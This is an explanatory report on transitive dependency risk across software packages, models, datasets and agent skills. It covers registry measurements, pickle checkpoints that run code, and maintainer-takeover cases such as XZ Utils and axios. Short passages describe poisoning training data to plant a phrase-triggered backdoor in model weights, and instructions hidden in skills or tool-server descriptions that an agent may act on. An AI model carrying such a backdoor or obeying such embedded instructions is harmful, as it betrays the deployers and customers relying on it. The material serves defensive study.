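# Transitive dependency risk in AI model, dataset and agent tool supply chains

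## What a transitive dependency is in an AI system

Developers usually build programs from components that other people have published, and most of those components rely on further components. A direct dependency is a component that a project names and uses itself, while a transitive dependency is one that the project inherits because one of its dependencies uses it. The project's developers may never have heard of a transitive dependency, yet it can run on their machines with the same permissions as their own code.

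AI systems inherit ordinary software in this way, along with other components such as models, datasets and written instructions. A chatbot may use a model that someone trained from an earlier model, on data that somebody else collected, and it may follow instructions that a stranger published. An attacker who alters any of these may reach systems whose owners never chose the altered component. The type of component determines how far the alteration spreads and how well defences designed for software packages work against it.

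### Packages, versions and the people who publish them

Most shared software comes in packages, which are bundles of code with a name, a version number and a list of the other packages they need. Developers download them from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. The list often gives a range of versions for a package. Copes's *The package-lock.json guide* gives the example of a project that requires the web framework Fastify at "^5.6.0", which allows npm to install 5.6.0 or any later release below 6.0.0. The project can then receive fixes without anyone editing it, but it can also receive a malicious release if an attacker publishes one within the range.

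Developers can pin the packages a project names to one exact version instead of a range, ideally together with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file's contents change. For inherited packages, they rely on a lockfile. npm's *package-lock.json*, for example, records the exact dependency tree so that later installs produce the same tree even if newer versions have appeared. If the project first installed a malicious version, it will keep installing that version until someone updates the lockfile or the registry removes the release.

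Each package has maintainers, people with the right to change or publish it. Many maintainers publish through a build pipeline, a series of automated steps that test the code, package it and upload the release. The pipeline needs registry credentials to upload, and a tool that runs inside it may be able to read those credentials. Such tools are also dependencies, but they do not appear in the finished package's dependency list.

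### Models, datasets, skills and tool servers

The closest equivalent to a popular software package is a base model, which other developers build on. They download it as a checkpoint, a saved file of the model's weights (the numbers set by training), and make derivatives from it. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data. An adapter adds a small set of weights without changing the originals, so its users must also load the base model. A merge combines the weights of several models, and quantization compresses a model's weights. Much of this sharing happens on Hugging Face, a hub that hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026.

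An adapter depends on its base much as one package depends on another. A fine-tuned or merged model instead contains an altered copy of its parent's weights. If the parent's publisher fixes a fault, someone has to remake the derivative for it to include the fix. Having a separate copy also gives some protection, because an attacker who takes over the parent's page cannot change existing derivatives.

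Records of these relations are much looser than a lockfile. A publisher can describe a model's origins in a model card, a text file with some structured fields at the top. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the fields for base models and training datasets take the component's identifier on the hub, and the examples show a name with no revision. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a set of course notes, advises anyone releasing an adapter to state the exact base model and revision, but Hugging Face does not require a model card.

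Agents add two more kinds of component. An agent is a language model run by a program that lets it take actions, such as searching files or sending messages. An agent skill is a package of written instructions that the agent loads to do a task. In Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, and optional scripts and reference documents. *Agent Skills Specification*, a short summary of that format, lists optional fields for the licence, general metadata, compatibility and permitted tools. None is meant for listing dependencies. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore had to search the metadata, prose and scripts for dependencies, which may be packages, other skills or outside services. They also cite complaints from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that people share copies of skills that no longer show the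 original repository or version.

The outside service is often a tool server, which offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for this. If the server runs on someone else's machine, its operator can change what it does without the agent's owner installing anything.

### Why opening a model file can run code

Many checkpoints, the files that store a model's weights, can run code when they are opened. PyTorch, a leading library for building neural networks, saves them by default with pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a pickle file as a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out one after another as it opens the file. Some of the instructions import code, and another calls a function with values that the file supplies. This lets pickle rebuild complicated objects,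 but it also lets whoever wrote the file choose which functions the reader's computer will call. Python's *pickle* documentation therefore warns against opening any pickle from an untrusted source, and recommends JSON, a plain text format, as a safer choice for untrusted data.

PyTorch has since reduced the danger. From version 2.6 onward, its loading function by default accepts only what it needs to rebuild weights and some simple types, and a file can no longer make it import other code, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026). A file could still make the program crash or stall, and *Serialization semantics* does not rule out memory corruption. Users can also turn the restriction off. The error message shown when a file fails the check includes this option and advises using it only for trusted sources. PyTorch's reference page for the function, *torch.load*, still warns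 against ever loading untrusted data.

Hugging Face went further with safetensors, a format that has no place for code. A safetensors file contains a JSON header that describes the weights, followed by the raw numbers. By April 2026 it was the default format for models on the hub, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

A model can still be unsafe even if its weights are safe, because its repository often holds more than weights. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain that a new model design may need its own Python code to specify how to apply the weights. They found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, is supposed to run such code only if the user sets the trust_remote_code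 option. The code then has all the user's privileges.

That consent step has failed. According to *CVE-2026-4372*, an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, a model's configuration file alone could make versions of transformers before 5.3.0 fetch and run code from a different repository, whatever the user had chosen. The victim acquired a transitive dependency by loading a model, and a search for Python files in the model's own repository could have found nothing. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, describes another fault in which the same library saved remote Python files to disk before checking whether the user had agreed.

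### An invented example

The following system and its numbers are invented. A furniture shop builds an agent to answer customers' questions about their orders. Its developers choose three components: a fine-tuned model from a hub, a library that connects the model to the shop's website, and a skill that explains how to handle refunds.

The library needs four packages, which need nine more. The shop's lockfile lists all 13 with their exact versions.

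The model's publisher made it by fine-tuning a chat model on a dataset of support conversations. Someone else had made the chat model from a base model and a dataset of sample instructions, and the base model's developers had trained it on a large collection of web text. The shop therefore inherits two models and three datasets. The model's card and the chat model's card together list both inherited models and the two smaller datasets. Neither card gives a revision, and no card mentions the web text.

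The refund skill tells the agent to use a second skill for looking up orders. The second skill contains a script that installs two packages and instructions that direct the agent to a courier company's tool server. The two packages need three more, which the registry lists by name and version range. None of these five packages is in the shop's lockfile, because the agent installs them while it is working, after the developers have built the product.

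| The shop's choice | What it inherits | Exact version on record | Name on record, version open | No record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 13 packages | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned model | 2 models, 3 datasets | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Skill | 1 skill, 5 packages, 1 tool server | 0 | 7 | Unknown software behind the server |
| Total | 25 components | 13 | 11 | 1, plus the unknown software |

Seven of the 25 components are one step away from the shop's choices, 14 are two steps away and four are three. The ratio of transitive to direct dependencies, known as amplification, is 25 to 3, or about 8.3. A developer who checked only the lockfile would cover a little over half of what the shop inherits. The imbalance can be far greater in real cases. Jia and colleagues found a web-design skill that declares no packages but inherits 1,754 of them through other skills.

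### Four ways a compromise passes on

Running code is the most direct way. A malicious release of any of the shop's 18 inherited packages could run code during installation or when the agent starts, with the agent's permissions. Model files and their accompanying code can do the same. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) documents four malicious models that its researchers found in circulation and reported to Hugging Face. One of them opened a reverse shell, a connection that gives an outsider a command line on the victim's computer. Hugging Face removed it within two days, but removing a model doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

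A model can also pass on behaviour it has learned. An attacker who adds examples to the dataset of support conversations may change how the fine-tuned model answers, perhaps only when a customer uses a certain phrase. Adding or altering training data for this purpose is called poisoning, and hidden behaviour that appears only under a certain condition is called a backdoor. Such behaviour is stored in the weights, so a safetensors file can carry it as easily as a pickle file can, and a scanner that looks for code will not detect it. Whether it survives further training has to be tested. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) analyses scan reports that use "backdoor" differently, to mean a hidden change in the model's architecture, which a scanner can look for in the file.

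An attacker can also reach an agent through plain language. The shop's agent reads the text of both skills and the tool server's descriptions, and it may act on an improper instruction in any of them. The outcome is less certain than with malicious code, because the agent may ignore the instruction or lack the permissions to carry it out. But the attacker needs no software flaw or script, and a reviewer who reads only the refund skill will miss whatever the order skill contains.

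Stolen credentials are a different route because they let an attacker move outside the dependency graph. Suppose that one of the shop's packages contains malicious code that copies an access token from the laptop of a developer who also maintains a public dataset. The attacker can now alter the dataset, although no dependency record connects it with the package and their only link is the developer. Siddiq and colleagues include a version of this in their threat model, in which an attacker hijacks a trusted maintainer's account and uploads a modified model to a popular repository, where users are more willing to let its code run. The incidents at LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, are also examples of this route. Credential theft tends to follow one of the other routes, since the attacker must first reach the place where the credentials are stored.

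### Exposure, compromise and harm

Writing on supply chains often confuses exposure, compromise and harm. Exposure means that a system has or can reach an unsafe component, whether or not the component ever ran. Compromise means that the attack took effect: the code ran, the model or agent acted as the attacker intended, or the attacker used stolen credentials. Harm is the resulting loss, such as the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger or a refund that was not owed. The shop could be exposed for a year, with a malicious file on its disk, without suffering compromise or harm.

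Exposure to a risky component does not always lead to compromise. Nguyen and colleagues note that a model with an unsafe file format poses little practical risk if nobody loads it, and the flagged model they found most often in their search of public code is a Hugging Face test file. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, which introduces a scanning service from the security company JFrog, says that code inside model weights "is not always malicious", so a flag may not indicate bad intent. A repository may also contain code that is not part of the loading process. Of the 128,487 Python files that Siddiq and colleagues collected, 67,009 could run when a user loads the model.

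Observing models as they run gives firmer evidence. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) applied this method to 77,974 models from Hugging Face and flagged 23 as suspicious. The researchers inspected all 23 by hand and confirmed that each was malicious. This does not show how many malicious models the method missed or whether anyone fell victim to the ones it caught. The researchers also excluded models that rely on external dependencies, about 12% of the total, which are the models for which inherited components matter most.

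Evidence about transitive dependencies comes mainly from graph measurements, incident reports, experiments and audits. A graph measurement counts the components a project can reach. It is good evidence of exposure across a whole registry, but it misses unrecorded links and does not show whether anything unsafe ran. An incident report can establish that a compromise happened, by what route, and sometimes the losses it caused. Incident reports are weak evidence of frequency, because victims do not notice or disclose every attack. Experiments allow researchers to change one thing and observe the effect, so they are the best way to find out whether, for example, a poisoned dataset affects a model's derivatives. The results hold for the models and conditions tested, and do not show how often real attackers do the same. Auditors compare a product's records with its actual contents or with a rule,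 which can show what the records leave out, but even a complete list of components does not show that any of them are safe.

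## Measurements of dependency graphs in software package registries

Transitive dependencies are easiest to measure in software registries, because most packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form. Researchers can join these lists into a graph and count each package's direct and indirect dependencies without installing anything. They have also collected malicious packages from real attacks to learn how attackers get into the supply chain and when their code runs.

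### Trust and reach in npm

In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) built a graph of the whole npm registry from its start in 2010 to April 2018, when it had 676,539 packages and 199,327 maintainers. They generally left out development dependencies, tools that only a package's own developers need, because npm does not install these with the package.

The researchers measured dependencies in both directions. A package's reach is the number of other packages that depend on it, directly or through a chain. Its implicit trust is the number of packages it depends on, at any depth. Average reach must equal average trust, because each pair in which one package depends on another counts once towards each, but graphs with the same average can carry very different risks. The researchers give two example graphs, each with six packages and an average reach of 5/6. In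 the first, five packages all depend on the sixth, so an attacker who took over the sixth would reach five others. In the second, no package has a reach of more than three.

The average npm package depended on 79 other packages and on the 39 maintainers who could publish them. Only 2.8 of these packages were direct dependencies, and the rest were transitive. The 10,000 most popular packages relied on fewer maintainers, about 20 on average, but 643 of them relied on more than 100 each.

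Reach was very uneven. Each of the top five packages reached between 134,774 and 166,086 others, or 20% to 25% of the registry. Each of 391 maintainers could affect more than 10,000 packages, and 20 maintainers together could affect more than half of npm. The researchers found those 20 by repeatedly adding whichever maintainer brought in the most new packages. This method does not always find the smallest group, so fewer might be enough. The event-stream package, which an attacker took over by persuading its owner to hand it on, reached 5,466 packages, and 1,165 other packages reached at least as many.

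These figures describe npm in 2018. The graph connects package names rather than versions, so a link shows that one package depends on another, but not that it would receive a particular bad release.

### Amplification across registries

*An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (Decan, Mens and Grosjean, 2017) found the same pattern outside npm. It compared seven registries as of January 2017, counting only the dependencies needed to install and run a package. Among packages with any dependencies, the median number of direct ones was 2 in each of Cargo (for Rust), NuGet (for .NET) and npm. Including indirect dependencies, the median was 41 in Cargo, 27 in NuGet and 21 in npm. The npm figure is well below Zimmermann and colleagues' 79, partly because theirs is a mean, which a few very large dependency trees can pull up.

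The dependency trees were also deep. More than half of the npm packages that depend on others but have no dependents themselves had a tree at least five levels deep. In Cargo, a quarter of such packages had a tree at least ten levels deep. Decan and colleagues suggest that JavaScript's small standard library leads developers to use packages for even basic functions. CRAN, the registry for the statistics language R, had shallower trees, which they attribute to its strict rules. CRAN tests packages against each other daily and archives those whose maintainers do not fix failures.

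Their comparison leaves out PyPI, where much machine learning software is published, because a Python package can work out its dependencies during installation. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, included it in a smaller study of 50 popular projects from each of ten registries. He used each registry's own tools to find out what a project would install, and then calculated its amplification:

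α = T / max(D, 1)

Here T is the number of transitive dependencies and D the number of direct ones. The max(D, 1) avoids a division by zero when a project names no dependencies. Five of the ten registries show how much the results vary:

| Registry | Mean amplification | Median amplification | Mean number of dependencies | Projects with amplification of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | 24.70 | 4.00 | 80.3 | 28% |
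| Go Modules (Go) | 4.48 | 1.67 | 34.9 | 6% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 4.32 | 0.96 | 83.7 | 12% |
| PyPI (Python) | 1.50 | 1.00 | 10.2 | 0% |
| Cargo (Rust) | 0.97 | 0.75 | 28.8 | 0% |

Arafat concludes that Java projects need more attention than npm projects, contrary to npm's reputation. The evidence for this ranking is weaker than the means suggest. Half of the Maven projects had an amplification of 4 or less, and a few projects with extreme values, up to 198.5, raised the mean. The comparison is also uneven because the npm figures include development dependencies, while the Maven figures cover only what a project needs to compile and run.

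Amplification is also a poor measure of exposure. The Maven and npm projects had almost the same number of dependencies on average, about 80 and 84, although their mean amplification differed nearly sixfold. A developer could lower the ratio by declaring inherited packages as direct dependencies, without removing any. Results also depend heavily on the method. Cargo has one of the lowest amplifications here but had the largest median tree in Decan and colleagues' study, which covered the whole registry and left out development dependencies.

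The low figure for PyPI is mildly reassuring for AI developers, but it describes individual popular packages. An application that combines several of them would inherit the dependencies of each.

### How deep the Log4j flaw sat

A flaw in Log4j, a popular Java logging library, let attackers run code on other people's machines. It was disclosed publicly on 9 December 2021. Google (2021) searched every version of every package in Maven Central and, a week after the disclosure, counted 35,863 packages with at least one version that depended on the affected code. These made up more than 8% of the registry. Only about 7,000 of them used Log4j directly. In most cases Log4j was five levels down the dependency chain, and in some it was nine.

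Google's first count of affected packages was too high because it included packages that depended on either of two parts of Log4j, and a later correction to the advisory listed only log4j-core as vulnerable. The revised count was over 17,000 packages, or about 4% of the registry. That was still twice the average for flaws in Maven packages, for which the median is below 0.1%. The depth figures still cover both parts.

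Deep dependency chains slow repairs because Java developers commonly specify one exact version of a dependency, so a fix at the bottom of a chain often has to wait for the maintainer at each level to publish a new release. About 13% of the packages in the original count had a fixed version in less than a week. For earlier critical flaws in Maven packages, the figure was 48%, even after much more time.

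The version ranges common in npm let a fix spread at the next build, although Google notes that they can also let in new problems. Exact versions keep out a new malicious release but leave old bugs in place for longer, so it is hard to handle both risks with one policy.

### How attackers get in

*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) examines 174 malicious packages that attackers published on npm, PyPI and RubyGems (for Ruby) between 2015 and 2019. In 61% of cases, the attacker used typosquatting, which means giving a package a name so close to a popular one that people install it by accident. The next most common method was to infect an existing package, often by using stolen credentials.

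Duan, Alrawi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages*, found a similar order among 651 malicious packages from the same three registries, with typosquatting most common and the takeover of maintainers' accounts second. They had found 339 of the packages themselves by scanning more than a million, and the registries confirmed and removed 278 of the 339.

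A count of packages understates the importance of takeovers. A typosquatted package starts with no dependents and has to wait for someone to make a mistake, whereas an attacker who takes over an existing package gains its whole reach at once. Duan and colleagues looked at four such packages with 776 million downloads between them. When they added the downloads of packages that depend on those four, the total rose to 3.46 billion, or 4.5 times as many. (They call this amplification too, but it compares downloads, not transitive and direct dependencies.)

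Downloads are a very loose guide to the number of victims because the totals include clean versions and repeated downloads by automated builds. One of the four, rest-client, had 114 million downloads. To look for actual infections, Duan and colleagues searched a large internet provider's records for lookups of the address used by the malicious version, and found ten in the month of the attack. One provider's records cover only part of the internet's traffic, but the gap between downloads and lookups is still very large.

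Attackers have also used transitive dependencies to spread malicious code. Ohm and colleagues describe a PyPI package called python3-dateutil that contained no malicious code itself but depended on jeilyfish, a package that downloaded a script for stealing cryptographic keys. Jeilyfish had been on PyPI unnoticed for almost a year when python3-dateutil appeared, and PyPI deleted both packages two weeks later.

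In *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (2022), Ladisa, Plate and colleagues tried to list every way to attack an open-source supply chain, whether or not anyone had used it. They listed 107, supported by 94 real attacks or vulnerabilities, and sorted them into three groups: publishing a new malicious package, imitating the name of an existing one, and subverting a legitimate one. Subversion has by far the most entries because an attacker can interfere with the source code, the build or the distribution. The number of entries indicates how much a defender has to protect, not which methods are common. The taxonomy leaves out maintainers who attack their own users. For example, in 2022 the maintainer of node-ipc, an npm package with more than 600,000 weekly downloads, added code to corrupt files on computers in Russia and Belarus, according to *Open Source, Open Threats?*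 (2025).

The collections contain only attacks that somebody noticed, and often only those whose code survived. Ohm and colleagues identified 469 malicious packages but could obtain the code of only 174, none of them from Maven Central. Both collections end in 2019. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites industry reports of a sustained rise in malicious packages since then, and states that recent attacks have come through legitimate maintainers and ordinary updates. If so, a package's reach matters more now than it did when most attackers relied on users mistyping package names.

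### The chance that at least one dependency is compromised

A simple formula shows why the number of dependencies matters even if each one is fairly safe. Suppose that every package has the same probability p of compromise in a given year, and that what happens to one package has no bearing on the others. One package stays clean with probability 1 − p, and n packages all stay clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one is compromised is therefore:

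P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For the average npm package, n is 79. If p is 0.1%, then (0.999)^79 is about 0.924 and P is about 7.6%. The 0.1% is only an assumption. If p is 0.01%, P falls to about 0.8%, and if p is 1%, P rises to about 55%.

The assumption of independence fails even within one project. The 79 packages have only 39 maintainers, so one stolen account may let an attacker change several packages at once. If every attack came through an account, and each account had a 0.1% chance of being stolen, n would be 39 and P would fall to about 3.8%. Attacks on the project would be less frequent, but each might affect several packages. Malicious packages also tend to come in groups. Of Ohm and colleagues' 174 packages, 157 belonged to 21 clusters of packages that shared code or depended on one another. The attacker behind the largest cluster published 11 packages within 15 minutes, and another 25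 within half an hour about two weeks later.

Independence fails more seriously across projects, because they share packages. If 1,000 projects have 79 dependencies each, p is again 0.1%, and no two projects have a package in common, about 76 projects will be affected each year, and nearly always between 50 and 100. If all 1,000 use the same 79 packages, the average is still about 76 a year, but no project is affected in about 92% of years, and all of them are affected at once in the rest.

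Real registries lie between these extremes, and their packages share many dependencies. Decan and colleagues found that in npm just 6% of the packages that others use accounted for more than 80% of all dependency links. In March 2016, the developer of left-pad, an npm package of only a few lines, removed it from the registry and broke more than 5,000 packages that depended on it, including some whose maintainers did not know they used it.

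The formula is a reasonable rough guide for the owner of one project, but it is misleading for anyone responsible for many, such as a large company or a government. For them, several years without an incident are weak evidence that the risk is low. The value of p also varies between packages. Attackers have more to gain from a popular package, but its users also tend to notice an attack sooner. Duan and colleagues found that malicious packages with many downloads usually lasted for less time.

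Concentration helps defenders by letting them start with a short list of maintainers or packages. In a simulation by Zimmermann and colleagues, vetting about 140 of the most influential npm maintainers halved the number of unvetted maintainers that an average package relied on. Vetting the 1,500 packages with the most dependents cut the number of unvetted packages tenfold. The simulation assumes that a vetted maintainer or package is never compromised.

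### Code that is never called

All these figures count packages, but a program may use only a small part of what it installs. For example, if an inherited package has a bug in its function for reading dates, an attacker cannot trigger the bug through a program that never calls that function, either directly or through other packages. Reachability analysis tries to identify such cases by tracing which functions a program can call. It is unrelated to reach in the earlier sense, since thousands of projects may depend on a package without calling its faulty function.

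Critics of dependency counts argue that much vulnerable code does no harm, and researchers who count dependencies partly agree. Zimmermann and colleagues report that up to 40% of npm packages relied on code with a publicly known vulnerability, but they caution that a program may use a vulnerable library safely. Arafat calls the number of dependencies a proxy for risk, but accepts that 100 well-maintained packages may be safer than 10 neglected ones. Some npm developers surveyed in *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026) complained of "too much noise" in security notifications, which makes real threats hard to pick out.

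The objection is strong for accidental bugs. Nobody planned where the bug would be, so an attacker has to find a path to it through the calls the program already makes, and often there isn't one. Log4j was a bad case partly because many versions enabled the dangerous feature by default, and programs call their logging libraries all the time.

It is much weaker for malicious code, because the attacker decides when the code runs. An npm package can include a script that runs during installation. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, the scripts of every inherited package run too, with all the permissions of the user who runs the installation. These scripts run even if the program never calls the package or never starts. In Ohm and colleagues' collection, 56% of the malicious packages began their malicious behavior on installation.

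Another 43% waited until a program was running, but they did not all need the program to call one of their functions. When a Python program imports a package, Python runs the package's `__init__.py` file, so malicious code there acts before the program uses any of the package's functions. Similarly, a pickle checkpoint can run code as soon as a program loads it. In JavaScript, a malicious package can replace functions that the program already uses, so an ordinary call runs the attacker's version. Some of the 43% did need a call to one of their own functions, and reachability analysis could rule those out, but Ohm and colleagues do not say how many there were.

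Even when malicious code runs, it does not always do damage. In the same collection, 41% of the packages first checked a condition, such as the operating system, the presence of another package or the balance of a cryptocurrency wallet. Counts of exposed projects can therefore overstate the harm from malicious packages too, but tracing a program's calls would not show which projects were unharmed.

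## Cases of deceived or replaced maintainers

An attacker who controls a maintainer's account, or becomes a maintainer, can reach the users of every package that maintainer can publish, without needing a flaw in the code. Four attacks between 2018 and 2026 worked this way, and the people involved have publicly described all of them. The attackers' preparations took from a few hours to more than two years.

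### event-stream

Dominic Tarr wrote event-stream, an npm package for handling streams of data, and later lost interest in it. According to Wayne's *STAMPing on event-stream*, Tarr made his last significant contribution in 2014 and afterwards only merged other people's changes. The package still had more than 1.5 million downloads a week. In 2018 a stranger using the name right9ctrl emailed Tarr and offered to maintain the package, and Tarr handed it over.

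The malicious code was in a second package, flatmap-stream, so a reviewer who read only event-stream's own code would not have found it. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* dates flatmap-stream's first, harmless version to 5 August 2018. On 9 September the new maintainer released event-stream 3.3.6, which depended on flatmap-stream, according to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018). Only version 0.1.1 of flatmap-stream was malicious, and event-stream's version range allowed that version to be installed.

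The attacker targeted one product, a bitcoin wallet called Copay. When Copay's developers built a release, the malicious code altered the finished app to steal the keys of accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. The developers first said that no affected version had reached the public, but later confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 contained the code. BitPay, the company behind Copay, was still investigating whether anyone had used the code against customers when eWeek published *Node.js Event-Stream Hack Exposes Supply Chain Security Risks*.

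The number of affected packages depends on how far down the dependency chain one counts. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream* gives more than 1,500 dependent packages, and Wayne gives almost 4,000 that used event-stream or one of its dependents. Zimmermann and colleagues' graph, which follows chains of any length, gives 5,466. The code did nothing in any of these packages unless it was running in Copay's build.

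Developers discovered the attack because it made nodemon, a programming tool that depended indirectly on event-stream, print a warning about an outdated encryption function. One developer noticed the warning in late October, and another, Ayrton Sparling, traced it to the attack about three weeks later. npm removed the malicious releases on 26 November, 78 days after event-stream 3.3.6 came out.

Many developers asked why Tarr had given a popular package to someone he didn't know. In his *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018), he replied that he had written it for fun, no longer used it and got "literally nothing" from maintaining it. Sharing publishing rights with contributors had long been common among npm developers, and he had done it before. He expected that many other packages had also become a burden to their authors.

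### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins with a harmless patch that someone calling themselves Jia Tan sent to the project on 29 October 2021, and more patches followed. From April 2022, two other accounts, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed its maintainer, Lasse Collin, to hand it over.

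Collin answered that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". By the end of June he described Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer. Jia Tan could change the code directly by December 2022 and published their first release in March 2023. Many of the email addresses in the pressure campaign appear nowhere else on the internet, which suggests that the attacker invented their owners.

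The backdoor was released in version 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch. Most of it was inside compressed test files, which reviewers had little reason to examine. The script that activated it was in the release archive that Linux distributions download, but not in the public source repository. Collin confirms in *XZ backdoor* (2024) that Jia Tan created and signed the affected archives, so checking the signature would not have protected users.

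The attacker's target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not itself use XZ's compression library, but Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora modify it to work with systemd, which manages other programs on those systems. Systemd's library depended on XZ's, and this indirect dependency would have let the attacker run commands on a server without logging in. On Arch Linux and other distributions that don't make this modification, OpenSSH did not depend on XZ.

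The systemd developers, unaware of the attack, were about to break the dependency chain it relied on. On 29 February a contributor proposed to stop linking XZ's library, as part of an effort to reduce systemd's dependencies, and the project accepted the change on 5 March. Meanwhile, Jia Tan was urging Fedora and later Ubuntu to adopt the new XZ release, and an account called Hans Jansen was doing the same at Debian.

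Andres Freund, a developer who says he is not a security researcher, discovered the backdoor because logins were using too much processor time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he reports that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 without it. He published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the release. Few distributions had adopted the release by then, mostly in their own pre-release versions.

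### chalk and debug

Josh Junon helped maintain many small npm packages, including chalk, which colours terminal text, and debug, which prints diagnostic messages. The 18 packages in this attack had about 2.6 billion downloads a week in total, according to *We Got Lucky* (Eriksen, 2025). Junon had never planned for so much responsibility. He told Eriksen that one of the packages, a tiny utility for rearranging lists of values, had reached 300 million downloads a week.

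On 8 September 2025, Junon followed a link in an email that seemed to come from npm's support team and asked him to reset his two-factor authentication. He explained the mistake the same day in an online discussion, *NPM debug and chalk packages compromised* (2025). He used a password manager, which can protect against phishing by not filling in a password on the wrong site, but he had not set up that feature on his phone. He had also had a long week and "a panicky morning". The attackers had found his npm-only email address in the registry's public data.

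The attackers began publishing malicious versions at around 13:00 UTC, according to fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised* (2025). Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, saw the company's automated alerts and messaged Junon about an hour after the first malicious release. Junon could do little because the attackers had changed his login details, locking him out for nearly 12 hours. A clean version of chalk was still available by 15:50 UTC, so somebody else must have had permission to publish it.

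The release spread very quickly. Eriksen cites an estimate by the security company JFrog that the malicious versions were downloaded 2.6 million times. Wiz, a cloud security company, found the malicious code in 10% of the cloud environments it examined. Harm was much rarer. The code tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments in web browsers and had no effect on servers or command-line programs, according to OSV's *debug@4.4.2 contains malware after npm account takeover* (2025). Decipher's *Targeted Attack Compromises Popular npm Packages* (2025) cites an analysis by the security company Socket that found about $600 in total in the attackers' wallets.

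### axios

Axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026), 174,000 npm packages depend on it. Published figures for its weekly downloads range from 3 million (Datadog) to 300 million (Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat*). Amazon gives a figure of more than 100 million, and The Hacker News' *UNC1069 Social Engineering of Axios* (2026) gives a similar one.

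The attackers published two malicious versions of Axios on 31 March 2026. Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer, had posted a post-mortem by 3 April, when *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering* (Willison, 2026) quoted from it. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) later copied large parts of it to a security mailing list.

By Saayman's account, the attackers first approached him about two weeks before the release. Someone posing as the founder of a real company invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding, apparent staff profiles and links to its posts. They then arranged a video meeting that several people seemed to attend. During the meeting he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date, and he installed what he took to be an update for the meeting software. It gave the attackers remote control of his computer,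 and with it his npm account, although he had two-factor authentication switched on. On the day of the attack he suspected instead that someone had used one of his recovery codes, so even a victim's early explanation of an incident can be wrong.

The attackers added one package, plain-crypto-js, to axios's dependencies. Axios never used it, but the package's installation script downloaded the malware. In a project that inherited axios through another package, plain-crypto-js would have been at least two steps away from any package the developers had chosen.

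Outside observers detected the attack at about 01:00 UTC, some 40 minutes after the first malicious version appeared. Users reported it on GitHub, but the attackers deleted the reports through Saayman's account. Another maintainer, known as DigitalBrainJS, warned users and contacted npm, but could not lock the attackers out because Saayman's account had more permissions. npm removed the malicious versions at 03:15 according to the post-mortem, or at about 03:40 according to Datadog.

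The extent of the harm is unclear. SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Target High-Profile Node.js Maintainers* reports that more than 3 million users probably installed the malicious versions. Datadog found programming errors that kept the malware from working fully on Windows and Linux, so many of those installations may not have given the attackers control.

| Case | What the attacker gained | First known step to malicious release | Time available | Spread | Who noticed, and how |
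|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream | Ownership of the package | About 5 weeks | 78 days | Thousands of dependent packages, but active only in Copay | A developer, through a warning in another tool |
| XZ Utils | A trusted role as co-maintainer | Almost 28 months | 34 days until disclosure | Mostly pre-release versions of Linux distributions | A developer, through slow logins |
| chalk and debug | One maintainer's npm account | Probably hours | Hours | 10% of the cloud environments Wiz examined | Security companies, through automated scans |
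| axios | The lead maintainer's computer and accounts | About 2 weeks | About 3 hours | Perhaps 3 million users | Outside observers, who reported it publicly |

### Approaches to other projects

The XZ attack prompted other projects to recheck their own email. On 15 April 2024 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the OpenJS Foundation, which both support open-source software, published a joint warning, *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024). It describes a "credible takeover attempt" on an OpenJS project. The OpenJS Foundation had received a series of similar emails under different names. The emails asked for urgent updates to fix critical vulnerabilities but gave no details, and their senders wanted to become maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Open Source Leaders Warn of XZ Utils-Like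 Takeover Attempts*.

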